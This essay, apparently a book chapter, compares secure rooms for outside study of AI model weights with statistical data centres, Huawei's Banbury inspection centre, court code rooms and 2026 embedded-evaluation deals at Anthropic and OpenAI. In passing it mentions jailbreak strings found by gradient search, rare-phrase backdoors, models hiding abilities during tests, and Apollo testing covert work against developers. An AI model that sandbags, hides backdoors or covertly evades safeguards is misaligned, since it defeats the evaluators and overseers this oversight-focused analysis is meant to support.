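A "low" rating for data in the research data centre means that researchers see detailed records, and the other four dimensions provide most of the protection. Registered users can download files, so the office has little control over how they use them and has to reduce the detail beforehand. Meta's release of LLaMA to approved researchers resembled this second method, with weak control over settings and outputs, but Meta handed over the complete weights instead of reducing the data to compensate.

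In the last row, the office creates an artificial dataset that resembles the real one. The researcher writes and tests her code on it, then sends the code to the office, which runs it on the confidential records and checks the results before releasing them. The US Census Bureau has done this with data from its Survey of Income and Program Participation. Casper and colleagues similarly propose that auditors develop tests on mock models. This approach can work well when the researcher knows exactly what to run, but less well when each result determines the next experiment.

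### Sliders or a house of cards?

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, reject the equaliser comparison. They call the framework a "house of cards", arguing that its dimensions depend on one another, so a weakness in one often undermines the rest.

Statistical research centres cannot easily make up for weak vetting of researchers with other safeguards. Careful project review offers limited protection against an untrustworthy researcher because she writes the description of her own project. Remote access does not help much either, since she can record her screen. A very secure room is not an easy substitute for vetting because such rooms normally admit only people who have passed strict vetting. Even there, a determined visitor can memorise confidential information and take it with her.

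Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 100 visitors who pass vetting is dishonest, and that project review and output checking would each stop nine leaks in ten. If the controls fail independently, the chance of a leak is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 visits. But if a dishonest visitor can always write an acceptable proposal and disguise what she takes out, the chance is one in 100, and adding more reviews that she can also fool would not reduce it.

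Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework sets no standard for what counts as safe, so an organisation can apply it badly and still claim to follow it. They say it does not favour strong technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to published figures. They add that it assesses risk at one moment, although later data releases can make it easier to identify people in earlier ones. Computer security specialists, by contrast, ask what kind of attacker could defeat a system and how long its protection will last.

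Bailie and Gong respond that most criticism of the Five Safes concerns the guidelines for applying it rather than its underlying theory of risk. They accept that the framework does not measure safety numerically, and recommend using it to organise decisions. They also point out that differential privacy covers only parts of the data and output dimensions, so an office cannot use it to decide whom to admit or which projects to approve.

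This reply answers the charge that the framework is useless without numbers, but it does not fully answer the house-of-cards argument. Bailie and Gong say the dimensions are related yet independent because a change in one need not affect the others. That is true of an office's decisions, since the office can tighten output checks without changing its vetting. But Culnane and colleagues are concerned with failures, and one dishonest person can cause several controls to fail together.

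An enclave should therefore include controls that work even if a visitor is dishonest. The size of the weights provides one, because a visitor with only a screen and keyboard cannot carry out 2 terabytes. Culnane and colleagues accept that a physically and technically secure research environment can add significant protection, but they consider the auditing and output checks it needs costly and hard to scale. An enclave would also need a separate security standard, such as RAND's SL1 to SL5 scale, which defines protection by the attackers it must withstand.

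### Applying the Five Safes to the example model

Bailie and Gong define a statistical use of information as one meant to describe a population rather than the particular people or firms in the records. An economist at a statistical research centre may report that small firms near closed factories lost jobs, but not what happened to one named firm. A researcher visiting an AI enclave, by contrast, wants to make a claim about one named model. The enclave has to let that claim become public while protecting the model's weights and the company's trade secrets. It also has to protect people outside who could be harmed if someone misused the model or a method for breaking its safeguards.

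**Projects.** The Census Bureau's requirement to show that public data are not enough would suit an enclave well. A researcher who wants to build a lie detector for the example model would have to explain why an open-weight model or an API that returns activations would not be enough. The Bureau's rules on scope would suit an enclave less well. The Bureau rarely allows a project to expand and won't release results outside the approved topic, but a researcher studying a model's internals often does not know what she will find. An enclave should therefore approve a line of investigation and allow some freedom within it.

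Two other Census rules would be harmful in an AI enclave. The Bureau bans the use of its data for commercial, regulatory or enforcement purposes, which helps to assure people and firms that their answers will not be used against them. In an enclave, the same ban would exclude much of government testers' work. The Bureau also requires projects to benefit its own programmes, and the handbook states that nobody has a right to access. If an AI company required projects to benefit its own programmes, it could reject any project likely to embarrass it.

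**People.** Statistical centres have an advantage because the law makes disclosure a crime, while a company that invites outsiders to study its model may have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements. The economist's oath lasts for life, but a model's commercial secrets may lose value as better models replace it. A shorter duty of confidentiality might be enough for some of those secrets, though not for information that would still help someone misuse a model.

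**Settings.** The analogy is strongest here, and the weights may even be easier to protect than personal records. If a screen shows 100 records of 100 characters each, one photograph could reveal confidential information about 100 people. A photograph of the same 10,000 characters' worth of the example model's weights, written in hexadecimal, would capture one part in 400 million of them. But a photograph of a short document about the model's design could reveal a valuable secret, so an enclave still has good reason to ban the phones that US centres allow.

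Unlike an enclave with its own isolated computers, a US FSRDC has terminals that connect to central servers through a virtual private network, although the system is cut off from the internet. An AI company could use the same design to serve rooms in several cities from one copy of the weights. This would avoid the cost of installing the model at every site, but the connection would give attackers another target.

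ONS removes identifying details before researchers see its records. The UK Data Service's *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service SRS* gives names, addresses and dates of birth as examples. The economist rarely needs this kind of detail, so her analysis loses little. The example model has no similar set of weights that a company could remove. If the company deleted or altered some weights, the researcher would be studying a different model, and her results might not apply to the original.

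The company could still limit what it provides, for example by supplying one checkpoint instead of the full series or by withholding the training data. But gradient-based search uses the whole model, so "safe data" offers little protection for the research that most needs the secure room.

The Five Safes framework lets a service hold highly sensitive data if the four dimensions other than safe data protect it. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* that secure research services often do this with health records. An AI enclave would have to do the same with a complete model. If Culnane and colleagues are right that controls fail together, losing one is more serious than suggested by the comparison to a graphic equaliser, in which stronger controls make up for a weaker one. An enclave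 that also held training data could at least remove personal details from it in the usual way.

Staff who check outputs at statistical research centres mostly look for results that depend on too few people or firms. A checker would learn little about a lie detector by counting examples, and she cannot read its parameters as she would read a table. Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 UK and 6 international research services and found that none had mature procedures for releasing trained models. The risk for those services was that a model might reveal the records used to train it. In an AI enclave, the checker would have to consider whether the detector revealed anything about the proprietary model being studied.

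Even ordinary checking of research outputs requires skilled staff. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes the work as slow and costly, and cites a warning that staff shortages are already preventing secure research services from growing. The toolkit automatically checks tables and statistical models for common problems and leaves the decision to a person. An AI enclave could similarly automate file-size limits, but it would need specialists to examine unfamiliar outputs.

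Reviewers at an AI enclave also have to consider whether a result is dangerous in itself. For instance, a gradient-based search might produce a line of text that makes the example model ignore its safeguards. Publishing that line could help people misuse the model, even though it would reveal almost nothing about the weights. Statistical disclosure checks don't test for this kind of danger, because they are designed to protect the people and firms in the data.

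Finally, the Five Safes do not assess the organisation that controls the data. Bailie and Gong describe the framework as a self-assessment by a statistical office, which has a duty to support research as well as to protect confidentiality. An AI company has a commercial reason to protect its secrets and may have no duty to let anyone study its model. It could satisfy all five dimensions by rejecting every critical project and blocking every unfavourable result. If the enclave is meant to support independent research, someone outside the company needs a say in which projects go ahead and which findings are released.

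## What have companies' source-code inspection rooms achieved?

A source-code inspection room protects a company's own technology, as an AI enclave would, so it is a closer precedent than a statistical centre, which protects records about other people. In these rooms, outsiders read a company's secret source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build a program. Governments have used them to look for security flaws, and lawyers to gather evidence. A British centre that examined equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei left an unusually full public record.

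### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government, which wanted to manage the risk of phone companies using Huawei equipment in their networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for its work, but British security experts staffed it (Edwards, 2026, *For Britain, China remains a ‘threat’*).

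The staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain's intelligence services require of their own members. The process typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until it ended. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, one recruit failed vetting in 2018 after starting work, and three had failed the year before. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and could not grow quickly, because few people had both the skills and the background to pass.

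When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, both the government and Huawei had to approve the building. Government security teams judged it secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. An AI enclave could use the same dual approval, since the company would want to know that its weights were safe and the government would have its own security concerns.

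The annual programme of work was approved by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, rather than by Huawei. The NCSC first discussed priorities with the phone companies and HCSEC. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior managers. An Oversight Board, set up in 2014, brought together officials, phone companies and Huawei. The head of the NCSC chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

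Each year, security-cleared auditors from the accounting firm Ernst & Young tested whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei had fulfilled six of nine hardware requests late and had been slow to renew the letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money, hiring and purchases. The Board concluded that neither problem had damaged the centre's independence.

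A more serious problem arose in 2020, when uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill led to a "contractual matter" that in practice limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. The Board objected that no contract or negotiation should constrain that choice. An AI company could similarly shape an enclave's findings, without interfering with them directly, by controlling which models it supplies.

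### What the engineers found

The engineers studied single products, and they built replicas of the phone companies' systems to study whole networks. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019, or about one per staff member each year. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. That pace would be far too slow for AI companies that replace their models within months.

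Staff could do the core work only inside the secure building. When the pandemic limited how many people could enter, product evaluations fell to 24 in 2020, though staff used some of the lost time to develop tools. An enclave that allowed no remote work would be just as vulnerable to a closure.

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. In its study of software for 4G base stations, it found that an earlier release contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common library for encrypted connections, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the later release, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

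The engineers also found code that undid a safety measure. Huawei's coding rules required programmers to copy data with functions that check whether it will fit in the available memory. In several places, a definition elsewhere in the code replaced the checked function with an unchecked one, so a programmer would see a call to the safe function but the product would run the unsafe one. Someone who could only send messages to a base station, without seeing the code, would have struggled to discover this.

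The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe they came from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) responded that the Board's findings confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The findings did not support this claim, because the NCSC had assessed only the defects it knew about and could not yet show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks.

The centre found a flaw "of national significance" in 2019, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, and it was fixed before anyone could exploit it. TechRound reported that investigators considered the flaw so severe that they withheld it from Huawei. If that is right, the centre had to decide whether to tell Huawei, its owner, first. Researchers in an AI enclave could face the same choice if they found a way to defeat a model's safeguards, so the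 enclave would need a rule about whom to tell and when.

Finding problems was easier than getting Huawei to change how it worked. In 2010, the NCSC's predecessor demanded better control of software versions. In 2016, HCSEC described many of the remaining problems in a report, which Huawei rejected. The HCSEC Oversight Board later confirmed that these problems were present across the company's product lines. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on its engineering. By the end of 2020, it had fixed all the vulnerabilities HCSEC reported that year, but the Board still saw no overall improvement in software quality.

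### Why the Board gave only limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre's work gave assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the board offered only limited assurance, because nobody could trace the inspected source code to the programs in use. It also worried that Huawei's products would still depend on an outside component after the supplier stopped supporting it.

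The Board kept the same rating in 2019 and in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). It called the centre's staff world-class, and their inspections had made the risks clearer but had not made them small. Huawei's development methods varied so much between teams that the engineers could not assume that findings about one product applied to the next.

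Britain's decision in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks followed new American sanctions that May, and it does not prove that the centre failed. After an earlier round of sanctions, the NCSC had still believed it could manage the risk from Huawei's access products, the equipment that connects customers to a network. It changed its advice because it feared the new sanctions would stop it and the centre from providing enough assurance about some products. In 2022 the government sent 35 network operators legal directions to complete the removal by the end of 2027, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

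Politics mattered too. Edwards notes that a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 claimed "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party apparatus. Engineers could not settle whether that was true by reading source code, just as researchers could not tell whether an AI developer would keep its promises by studying its model's weights.

City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021, citing a Telegraph report that the then culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had shelved publication. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. An enclave's founding rules should therefore require publication, so that it does not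 depend on one minister.

### Is the inspected item the one in use?

Phone equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. An inspector compiles the source code herself and compares her binary with the one in the network. If they match, or if she can explain every difference, she has read the source code for what the network runs. The NCSC called this binary equivalence.

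The centre could not do this at first because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only a subset of the source code. When the company delivered everything again in 2017, every new package contained more code than before. Even with the full code, the results varied, because some of Huawei's compilers could produce different binaries from the same source and its build machines often held leftovers from earlier work. A mismatch could therefore mean that someone had changed the code, or only that the machine had different settings.

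After much work by both sides, one product could be built repeatedly from its source by early 2018. No phone company could install that version at the time, because it depended on other software versions that phone companies' networks lacked. Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds during 2020 and promised to meet it for all officially released versions sold to British carriers from that December. This came a decade after the centre opened. The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out that a match between source and product does not show whether the code is any good.

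For AI, the equivalent task is to show that the model in the room is the one the public uses. Part of this is easier, because nobody has to compile the weights. A standard hash function can reduce the example model's 2-terabyte file to a 32-byte fingerprint, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change the fingerprint. If the file on the company's public servers has the same fingerprint, the weights are the same.

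But companies often round the weights to save memory and computing power. If the company served the example model with one byte per weight instead of two, the public file would be 1 terabyte and its fingerprint would differ. The company could disclose its exact rounding procedure so that the researcher could round the weights herself inside the enclave and compare the fingerprints, much as HCSEC's engineers compiled source code.

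The weights are also only part of the product. The company adds standing instructions and filters, and may send some requests to a different model. A researcher who finds that the bare model answers a dangerous question has not shown that the public product would answer it. She needs copies of these other parts, with the date when the company used them.

The hardest step is getting a reliable fingerprint from the public servers, because outsiders would have to trust any fingerprint the company reported. The researcher could send the same 1,000 questions to the public product through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those from the model in the room. Large differences would suggest that the models or their settings differ. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that they match, because 1,000 questions would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase.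 Cryptographic proof of which model ran might eventually remove this uncertainty.

When a researcher tests a model before its release, her findings apply to the public product only if the company later releases the same version. The enclave should therefore record the model's fingerprint during her visit, so that it can be compared with the released version's.

### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's transparency centres

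HCSEC had government direction and published findings, but companies have also opened inspection rooms on their own terms, mainly to reassure customers. Microsoft opened its first transparency centre in 2014 at its headquarters in Redmond and added others abroad. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018, after the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

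| | Microsoft | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| Who can visit | Governments and international organisations in its Government Security Program | Government agencies, corporate customers and partners |
| What they can do | Read and analyse the source code of major products | Read source code with staff present, and rebuild software to compare it with the released version |
| What the public sees | General descriptions of the programme, but no regular report of visitors' findings | Some outside audits and counts of government data requests, but no regular report of visitors' findings |

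Kaspersky's offer to rebuild its software addresses the problem that held up the Huawei centre for years. However, antivirus programs download updates constantly, so a match on the day of a visit is weak evidence that the software will still match a week later. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in June 2024 even though the company had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. As with Huawei, opening the code did not remove a government's concern about who controlled the company.

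These centres are weak evidence that inspection rooms support independent research. A visiting agency may learn a great deal, but the public cannot tell how long it stayed, what it asked to see or whether it found anything. An AI company that opened a similar room could truthfully advertise that outsiders had inspected its model, without the public learning what they thought of it.

### Source-code rooms in American lawsuits

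Courts can give outsiders access to source code that a company would not offer voluntarily. In a US patent or trade-secret case, one side may need to read the other's code to prove its claim. A judge then issues a protective order setting the conditions for access. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order that many parties adapt.

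Under the model order, the company puts its code on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other computers. The computer is kept in a locked-down room, usually at the office of the company's lawyers. The opposing side's lawyers and approved experts can search the code but may not copy it to any device. The company may watch them, but only to check that they are not recording or copying. The opposing side can request paper copies of limited portions for court filings, expert reports or the trial, and must keep a record of everyone who inspects the code. Negotiated orders often ban phones, cap the number of printed pages and forbid visitors to copy lines of code into their notes.

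To limit the use of what people remember, the model order can also bar someone who has seen the other side's technical secrets from helping to write patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. An enclave could similarly ask visitors not to work on competing models for a fixed period, though this would be a heavy burden for an academic.

AI companies have already had to accept such rooms for their training data. In September 2024, authors who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman, agreed with the company on an inspection protocol. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. They had to leave phones, cameras and their own computers outside. They could take notes, on a computer that OpenAI provided if necessary, but could not copy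 training data into the notes.

The physical rules of this arrangement were similar to those of a research enclave, but its purpose was narrower. The lawyers wanted to know whether particular books were in the data, which they could establish by searching it, without running experiments on the model.

A parallel lawsuit by The New York Times and other newspapers showed that inspectors can lose work stored on a company's machines. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines the company supplied, and that its engineers had then erased some of their work. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers had to redo a large part. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the work deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a system change that the newspapers had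 requested. Whatever the cause, researchers in an enclave need backups of their work that the company cannot alter.

### What each arrangement made possible

The Huawei centre let the same cleared specialists study the company's products for years, build their own tools and check whether promised improvements had happened. They could not force Huawei to improve, and most of their detailed findings went to the government, the phone companies and Huawei. For AI, this arrangement would suit a permanent team of government testers better than an academic with a three-month project.

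Transparency centres let a company show its code to many customers and governments without giving up control of it. That makes them the easiest arrangement for an AI company to accept, but they give the public little independent information about what the visitors found.

Litigation rooms gave access even to outsiders whose interests directly opposed the company's, because a judge could settle disputes over what the company had to show them. However, these visitors could use what they found only for the case, and much of the evidence in such cases stays sealed. A research enclave would need something like the judge's power to overrule the company, and its researchers would need a right to publish, which the litigation visitors lacked. The closest evidence on whether AI companies will grant either comes from the few evaluators they have let work inside their offices.

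## On what terms have AI developers let outside researchers in so far?

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. The assessors can read internal documents, question some staff and publish their own conclusions. But the companies choose the assessors, decide what they see and can redact their evidence. No outsider can overrule the companies, whereas a judge can overrule the parties in a source-code dispute. The published terms cover documents and staff in more detail than model weights, so they are only partial evidence of how a company would treat visitors to an enclave.

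### Testing before release

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company named five outside testers, including the US and UK government institutes. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the versions it was about to launch.

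These tests are often rushed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that tests AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

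Companies also reviewed reports before publication. In 2025 OpenAI reviewed a report by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) on how OpenAI had tested its open-weight gpt-oss models. METR (2025) made one material edit, removing a comparison with an unpublished draft that OpenAI considered confidential. The report's conclusions did not change.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" at his company. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The agreement includes independent evaluation but does not explain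 how to carry it out.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making a model follow its developers' intentions), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

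Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The restriction on architecture may be partial. A shorter report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions only "certain model architecture details" and lists them among the things Anthropic can redact. Anthropic would have no need to redact these details if METR saw none of them.

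Reuters does not mention weights or activations, so it is unclear from the reporting whether METR can record activations or compute gradients. Access like that of a risk assessment team might not include either, since such a team may work mainly with a model's answers, test results and incident records. The architecture rule would complicate white-box research, because someone who wants to change the activations in one layer of the example model has to know at least that the layer exists and how many values it outputs. Anthropic could hide other details behind an internal tool, but an enclave for this kind of work could not keep the whole architecture secret from visitors.

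Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
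| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this in public | None |
| Third | Close to that of employees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Under the tiers, an evaluator therefore earns trust over successive projects, which may be reasonable when the company has never worked with that evaluator before. But a newcomer with unwelcome findings also has the weakest right to publish them. A university researcher visiting an enclave for the first time would probably start in the same position.

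### The October negotiations

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Any such ban evidently doesn't cover whole organisations, because METR now has agreements with both companies. The rules for individuals are less clear, but the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

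Anthropic replied that the claim about editorial control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

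These replies are compatible with much of what the sources described. A company that requires its approval only for newcomers' reports still controls those reports, and one that redacts confidential information has considerable power if it alone decides what is confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry. They are a problem for safety research because the facts a company most wants to hide, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones that determine how risky the model is.

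In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and disclose any limits on access or redactions. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Such access, which METR said should include the training code, would come closer to what an enclave is meant to offer than anything in the reported Anthropic terms.

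### What redaction leaves for the reader

METR used these publication rights earlier in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR published this criticism in full, alongside a second version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

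Anthropic later gave METR a private version of its August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So METR has been able to disagree with Anthropic in public, at least about how to interpret evidence.

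Publishing the evidence itself has been much harder. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed and polled Anthropic's staff and studied the benchmark scores of unreleased models to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had let it state its main conclusions about risk freely but had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

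Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This argument is plausible and would apply to many findings about how a powerful model works, but outsiders cannot assess it without seeing the redacted text.

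METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot repeat the analysis. That limitation is more serious because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. McCandlish described the project as separate from the embedded programme, which began later, so it is a precedent for the new terms but does not show how they work in practice.

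A company can influence a report without redacting anything. OpenAI at first offered METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, only two days for the Hugging Face investigation, though they eventually spent six. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that their worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

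### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (which specialises in interpretability). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what OpenAI announced about each assessor's task.

| Assessor | Task | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
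| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Samples from checkpoints, and records from training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of alignment | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs using interpretability tools | Model internals |

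Transluce and METR get a mixture of access levels on the scale from AL1 to AL3. They see documents and records that ordinary customers don't, but their access to the models themselves, as described, consists mainly of running them and reading their output. The records may still be valuable, because training data may have been what helped the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game.

Goodfire's work is closest to the research an enclave would host, because its staff will analyse the internals of models during training. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The pilot suggests that OpenAI will let outsiders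 work on a model's internals when it expects to benefit. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would admit an independent critic.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the contract terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff, each approved by OpenAI, are due to spend six weeks on site from early December, using OpenAI's devices. They can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

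Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Such a rule would defeat much of an enclave's purpose. A researcher could discover that the unreleased example model hides its abilities during tests, and the public would not find out unless the company released the model. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also appeal to this committee if OpenAI's executives have not resolved a dispute, though the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

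Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo could check the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If the records didn't establish it and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

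The engineer might also find it hard to talk to the assessors, because OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

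These terms fall short of Altman's promise in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. By that standard, the six-week and four-month arrangements are pilots, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

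### Who pays the evaluators?

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, in mid-September, was the consulting firm Accenture, working through its AI business Faculty. The planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture also has a commercial relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR reported that neither company acknowledged the potential conflict of interest in its press release. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

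The objection is that Accenture stands to lose business if its evaluators damage confidence in Anthropic's products. No evidence suggests that this has affected a finding, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. But the conflict of interest would exist even if every evaluator behaved well, because readers could not tell whether a favourable report reflected the model or Accenture's commercial interests. By 15 October, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

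Nonprofits have a weaker version of the same problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment and workspace. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. It disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

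An evaluator that refuses fees is still not independent if the company can withdraw the access its work depends on. Huawei funded its centre in Banbury while the British government directed it, and an AI enclave could similarly take a company's money if someone else decided which projects went ahead.

### Government institutes and Los Alamos

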